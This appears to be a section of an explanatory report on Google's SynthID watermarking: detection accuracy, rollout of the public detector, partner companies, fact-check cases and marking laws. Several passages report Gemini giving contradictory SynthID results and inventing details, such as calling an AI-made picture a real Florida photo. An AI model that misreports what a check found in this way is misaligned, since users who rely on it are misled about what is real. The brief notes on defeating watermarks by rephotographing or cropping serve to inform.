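Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the images are marked. Suppose a social network checks a million images, 1% of them marked, and the detector performs as SynthID-O did at the harshest settings. It correctly flags 9,972 of the 10,000 marked images and wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 unmarked ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If only 0.1% of the images are marked, it makes 997 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about half are correct.

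In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images with a mark, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

Fact-checkers usually have some reason to suspect the pictures they submit. If 30% of those pictures are marked, 99.8% of the same detector's flags are correct. The error rate that causes trouble in automatic scanning is therefore acceptable for checking individual suspicious pictures.

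Google DeepMind used a 0.1% false-positive rate to compare methods on equal terms. That isn't a published rate for the public detector, and Google could choose a much stricter threshold for it. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 unmarked images and still caught as many marked ones, 99% of its flags would be right even if only 0.1% of the images had a mark. The benchmark can't show whether it would still catch as many, because 0.1% of 10,000 photos is only ten photos for each edit, too few to measure much rarer errors.

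### Security and outside tests

The benchmark measures resistance to ordinary edits that aren't intended to defeat the detector. Preventing deliberate removal or forgery of the mark is harder. Gowal and colleagues concede that "achieving perfect security is impossible", so Google tries to make such attacks difficult and expensive, but *SynthID-Image* gives no success rates for them. The survey *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calls for adversarial tests of newer watermarks and warns that robustness to compression is not the same as robustness to changes in a picture's content. All 30 of Google DeepMind's edits were meant to leave the content essentially intact, so they don't show how often the mark survives when someone uses another company's AI editor to replace the background or add a person.

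The developer also ran these tests itself, on the partner variant rather than the version in its own products. The outside evaluations from 2026 are much smaller. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a trial of the SynthID check offered by OpenAI, which had begun to use the watermark that spring. The check flagged none of 200 real photos. That is reassuring, but it is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 photos without a false flag. The check flagged only 36 of 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, but most of them probably had no watermark to detect, because OpenAI was still introducing SynthID.

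There is some evidence that Google's public detector wrongly flags images. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that the detector labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. These five cases can't give an error rate without the number of genuine images people checked, and a poster may not know that a photo was edited with AI before they received it. But the cases do show that the benchmark's figures don't guarantee a correct result for an individual picture.

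Errors can also arise after the decoder has run. Lead Stories (2026), a US fact-checking site, tested Gemini's SynthID check with an AI picture of a robot, a real photo of a fact-checker and a short video of each. Gemini mixed up the results when it checked several files in the same chat. The chatbot that reports the result probably caused the mix-ups, since the watermark in a file doesn't depend on what else is in the conversation.

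### Video, audio and text

SynthID marks video by extending its image and audio methods to every frame, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The SynthID-O benchmark covers only still pictures, so it gives no detection rate for Veo 3's clips or their sound. For text, SynthID changes how a language model picks its words. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. SynthID draws several candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them, using scores that can be reproduced with a secret key. The detector later checks whether the chosen tokens have higher scores than chance would produce. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) classes this as a "distortion-free" method, meaning that the probabilities stay the same when averaged over the random scores. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Google tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini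 responses and found no change in users' satisfaction. The mark is weaker in factual answers, where the model has few alternative wordings, and after thorough rewriting or translation. Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* reports that Google released the text method publicly and described it in the journal *Nature*, so outsiders can study it more easily than the image version. One such study, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), tested the version in MarkLLM, an open research toolkit. The detector found only about 20% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, including a standard typing-test sentence. These results may not apply to Google's own detector.

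## Detection and labelling in everyday use

### Who could check, and when

When Veo 3 came out on 20 May 2025, hardly anyone outside Google could check for its watermark. Google announced the SynthID Detector that day, but only for early testers. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). A footnote to the post says that detection for video and text would follow "in the coming weeks", so at first even the testers couldn't use the detector on a Veo clip.

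The general public got its first detection tool on 20 November 2025, and it worked only on images. Anyone could upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). By then, Google had marked over 20 billion pieces of content, twice as many as in May. The app added video checks in December, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

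For almost seven months, people could make Veo 3 clips, but most viewers had no way to read the invisible mark in them. Users made more than 230 million clips in the first five of those months. The racist TikTok videos and the fake footage of cleared camps in Washington spread during that period, and viewers had to rely on a small logo or their own judgement.

Google extended the checks to Search and Chrome in May 2026, when it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). It opened the SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). By then, it had marked 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, and people were making more than a million checks a day in Search, Gemini and Chrome (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID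 Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

A million checks a day is small compared with the number of images and videos being marked. That total grew from 100 billion to 180 billion in under five months, which is well over 500 million a day, or more than 500 for every check. Most people evidently see AI media without checking it, which is reasonable for a birthday card but less so for news.

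The portal also has more requirements than a quick search. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that a Google representative confirmed there is no other way to get access. Rijo adds that the site sets daily limits, bans automated bulk checking and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

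### What the two answers mean

The portal returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark.

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a participating company's AI made or edited the file. According to the portal's help page, as described by Rijo, the system can "in very rare cases" flag an unmarked file. Confusion arises more often because the result uses the same wording for making and editing. Nano Banana can invent a whole scene, but people also use it to remove a stain from a shirt. Google's sample result says the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and warns that the file may have changed since. A politician's genuine photo could therefore return a correct positive result because an assistant had tidied up the background.

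A "not detected" result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The file may come from a tool that doesn't use SynthID, or a participating company's tool may have generated it before the company adopted the watermark. Heavy compression or editing may also have damaged the mark. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a test of the portal on a fake picture of Donald Trump with a Texas politician and a McDonald's mascot, which Novak had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. The portal correctly found no SynthID mark and displayed a warning that a "non-partner organization" might have generated the picture. Novak worries that many people will take a negative result to mean that a picture is real.

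Some simple arithmetic shows how little a negative result may mean. Let $q$ be the probability, before the check, that AI made a picture, and let $c$ be the share of AI pictures with a mark that the detector can still find. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that AI made the picture after a negative result is

$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c)+(1-q)}$$

If $q$ is 50%, a negative result lowers the probability only to 29% when $c$ is 60%, but to 9% when $c$ is 90%. Nobody knows $c$ with any precision. It is probably lower for deliberate hoaxes than for AI pictures in general, because a hoaxer can choose a generator that leaves no mark.

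### Which generators the portal covers

The value of $c$ depends mainly on how many companies take part. Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media to see if it was generated* (2025), published when Google announced the portal, noted that it would be of limited use until the watermark spread beyond Google. At the time, the chipmaker Nvidia was the only outside company using SynthID, for videos from its Cosmos model.

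The largest addition came in May 2026, when OpenAI began putting SynthID in its images alongside C2PA metadata and released its own checking tool. For the next few months, checking an image for both companies' marks required both tools, because Gemini recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's page recognised only OpenAI's. The October portal removed that need by reading marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming "soon". *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as a partner, but the company was not among the four on the portal at launch. A negative result for a sound clip therefore doesn't rule out that the voice was cloned with ElevenLabs, one of the best-known tools.

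Grok is outside the scheme, and so are open models that people run on their own computers. Even if the developer of an open model added a watermark, users could remove the step that applies it. Other large companies use rival marks, including Meta, whose mark is called Content Seal, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which marks media from its own apps. Both released public checkers in the summer of 2026, according to a review of detection tools by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an alliance of public broadcasters. Checking one suspicious picture thoroughly can therefore mean visiting three websites. The EBU also notes that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after Reuters had cropped them.

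SynthID's detector can also miss the mark in Google's own AI images. EBU staff photographed a screen showing one, and the detector didn't find the mark in their photo. A screenshot copies the pixels almost exactly, whereas a camera adds blur, glare, a slight tilt and the pattern of the screen itself. Photographing a screen takes no technical knowledge, though this single test doesn't establish how often the detector would miss the mark. Internet users also offer tools that they say remove the watermark.

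Some services try to avoid relying on AI companies to add watermarks by looking for other traces of AI generation. According to InfoQ (2026), Google sells businesses a service that checks still images for unusual noise and other artifacts, and it covers "other popular models" as well as Google's. Nvidia has a similar service for video, aimed at newsrooms, with which the EBU had mixed results. These tools can in principle detect a Grok image, but their results are estimates based on appearance, so a positive result is weaker evidence than a watermark.

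### The visible mark

Viewers can see a logo in the corner of a picture without having an account, using a detection portal or suspecting that the picture is AI-generated. Veo 3 clips had no such logo at launch. Google added a small "Veo" label after TIME's inquiry, but TIME pointed out that anyone could crop it out. Viewers could also miss it, as many commenters on the Washington clip seem to have done.

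Google never applied the visible mark to everything. When it launched Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, it kept the visible mark on pictures from free users and most subscribers, but left it off for subscribers to the expensive Ultra plan and developers using its AI Studio tool, on the grounds that professionals need images without it. In August 2026 it began letting users remove the visible mark, though the invisible one stays, as Bonk (2026) reports in *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*.

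There is a fair case for the change. A designer can't put a logo in the corner of a client's advertisement, and a determined hoaxer can crop it out on any phone. The logo may even mislead people if they learn to treat pictures without one as genuine.

But many people who reposted Veo clips in 2025 left the label in place, perhaps because they didn't notice it or didn't care, so a viewer who knew what to look for could identify the clips at a glance. Media Matters, 404 Media and the Australian fact-checkers also relied on it to connect clips with Google's model. If more clips now circulate without the label, anyone studying misuse will have to run them through a detector, and the public portal bans doing that in bulk. Google could help by giving researchers a way to check large collections of videos.

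### Fact-checks that relied on SynthID

Fact-checkers now regularly use SynthID's invisible mark. They also have more AI material to check. It makes up nearly a quarter of everything checked by the British charity Full Fact, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026).

In the summer of 2026 a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. McConnell had gone into hospital in June and had hardly appeared in public since, which made the picture plausible and hard to disprove. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* stresses that the mark had survived screenshots on several platforms, which agrees with Google DeepMind's laboratory results. The watermark had already exposed a fake arrest photo of Nicolás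 Maduro, the Venezuelan president, that January.

In September, soon after OpenAI adopted the watermark, a picture circulated of Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf. The watermark showed that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). A year earlier, Google's checks would have found nothing in such a picture.

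In a case from 1 December 2026, a watermark check contradicted two detectors that judge by appearance. Photos had spread of Trump apparently kissing his assistant Natalie Harp on a golf course. Comparing faces was enough to show that the woman wasn't Harp, but the photos could still have been real pictures of someone else. ZeroGPT, one of the first tools in Google's search results, rated the image "93% real", and a second detector also called it real with high confidence. The SynthID portal found an OpenAI watermark, as Novak (2026) reports in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*. A positive result from a watermark detector deserves far more weight than another tool's guess that the skin and lighting look natural, because the watermark is a signal that somebody deliberately added.

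Good fact-checks don't rely on the watermark alone. A picture of a huge crowd was said to show a march in Britain on 16 May 2026. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture had a Google watermark and had been online since February, which would disprove the caption even if the photo were genuine. When a "Maui Sunset" photo appeared to show Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein together, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) combined the "made or edited" result with a search that found no authentic version and no news reports. The search matters because "made or edited" could also describe a real photo that someone had retouched.

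These cases show that the watermark survives ordinary sharing often enough to be useful. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because fact-checkers seldom publish an article about a check that found nothing. All of them involve still images, so they provide little evidence of how well the watermark survives in Veo clips that people have cut together, captioned and reposted.

### Contradictory answers from Gemini

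Until October 2026 most people had to check for Google's watermark through a chatbot, which caused its own errors. Kohli and Richardson wrote that Gemini would look for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning" to give context. The user therefore receives generated text in which the result of the watermark check and a guess by Gemini can look the same.

In the most serious known case, on 22 January 2026, the White House posted a photo of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept uploaded both versions to Gemini, along with a cropped copy of the White House one, and asked about SynthID. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or altered the two images of her crying and that Noem's appeared to be the original.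 The Intercept published a story based on that answer.

Google then told The Intercept that it couldn't reproduce the result. When the reporters tried again, Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph", described Levy Armstrong as stoic and didn't mention SynthID. On a third attempt, it said a SynthID check had found no sign of Google's AI. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) adds that Google never explained the discrepancy, and that the reporters hadn't kept the exact wording of their first question.

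Nobody seriously disputes that the picture was doctored. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said she hadn't cried, and a White House spokesperson defended the post as a meme. It is still unclear whether someone used Google's AI to alter the picture. The first answer could have been a false alarm, or the third could have missed a real watermark. The chatbot seems more likely than the watermark decoder to have caused the conflicting answers, since the second answer got even the visible content of the picture wrong, and a decoder should give the same file the same score each time. But without Google's logs, that is only a guess.

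Lead Stories later found that whenever someone uploaded another file in the same chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first one. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) advised users to start a new chat for each file. Google announced a fix on 16 July, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm it. The fault doesn't obviously explain The Intercept's experience, because Gemini's first answer there had distinguished between the files.

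Gemini can also detect the watermark correctly but give false details about the image. Novak used Google's tools to make another version of his picture of Trump, the Texas politician and the mascot. Gemini correctly identified it as AI-generated or edited, but its answer described it as a real photo taken in Florida in March 2024, with the mascot added. Novak could find no such photo. A reader of that answer would believe that the two men had really met on the golf course.

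The separate portal avoids this kind of invention by returning a fixed result, which is a good reason to prefer it. It still makes some errors. Two weeks after it opened, Full Fact reported five disputed flags on politicians' pictures.

### Platform labels and marking laws

Most people will never open a detector, so it would help more if social networks checked for the marks and showed a label. In two tests from October 2025, they usually didn't show one. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a description they had to open. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted just over 500 AI images and videos on five platforms and found labels on only about 30% of them. Indicator's test is the better guide to how often labels appear, because the Post used only one video. Both tests predate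 several changes, including YouTube's move to label AI videos automatically.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect, with an exception for routine editing help. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire. These duties are narrower than the EBU's description, which says that all AI-generated or modified content in the European Union now needs a label. EU lawmakers also negotiated extra time for generators already on the market, so the August date doesn't apply equally to every product. Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking on 24 July, according to Massin.

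California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, set the same starting date of 2 August 2026. It requires makers of generators with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one as an option, and provide a free detection tool. The last requirement may be one reason so many companies opened their detection tools in 2026. Google's decision to make the visible mark removable fits these rules. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the provenance data they find.
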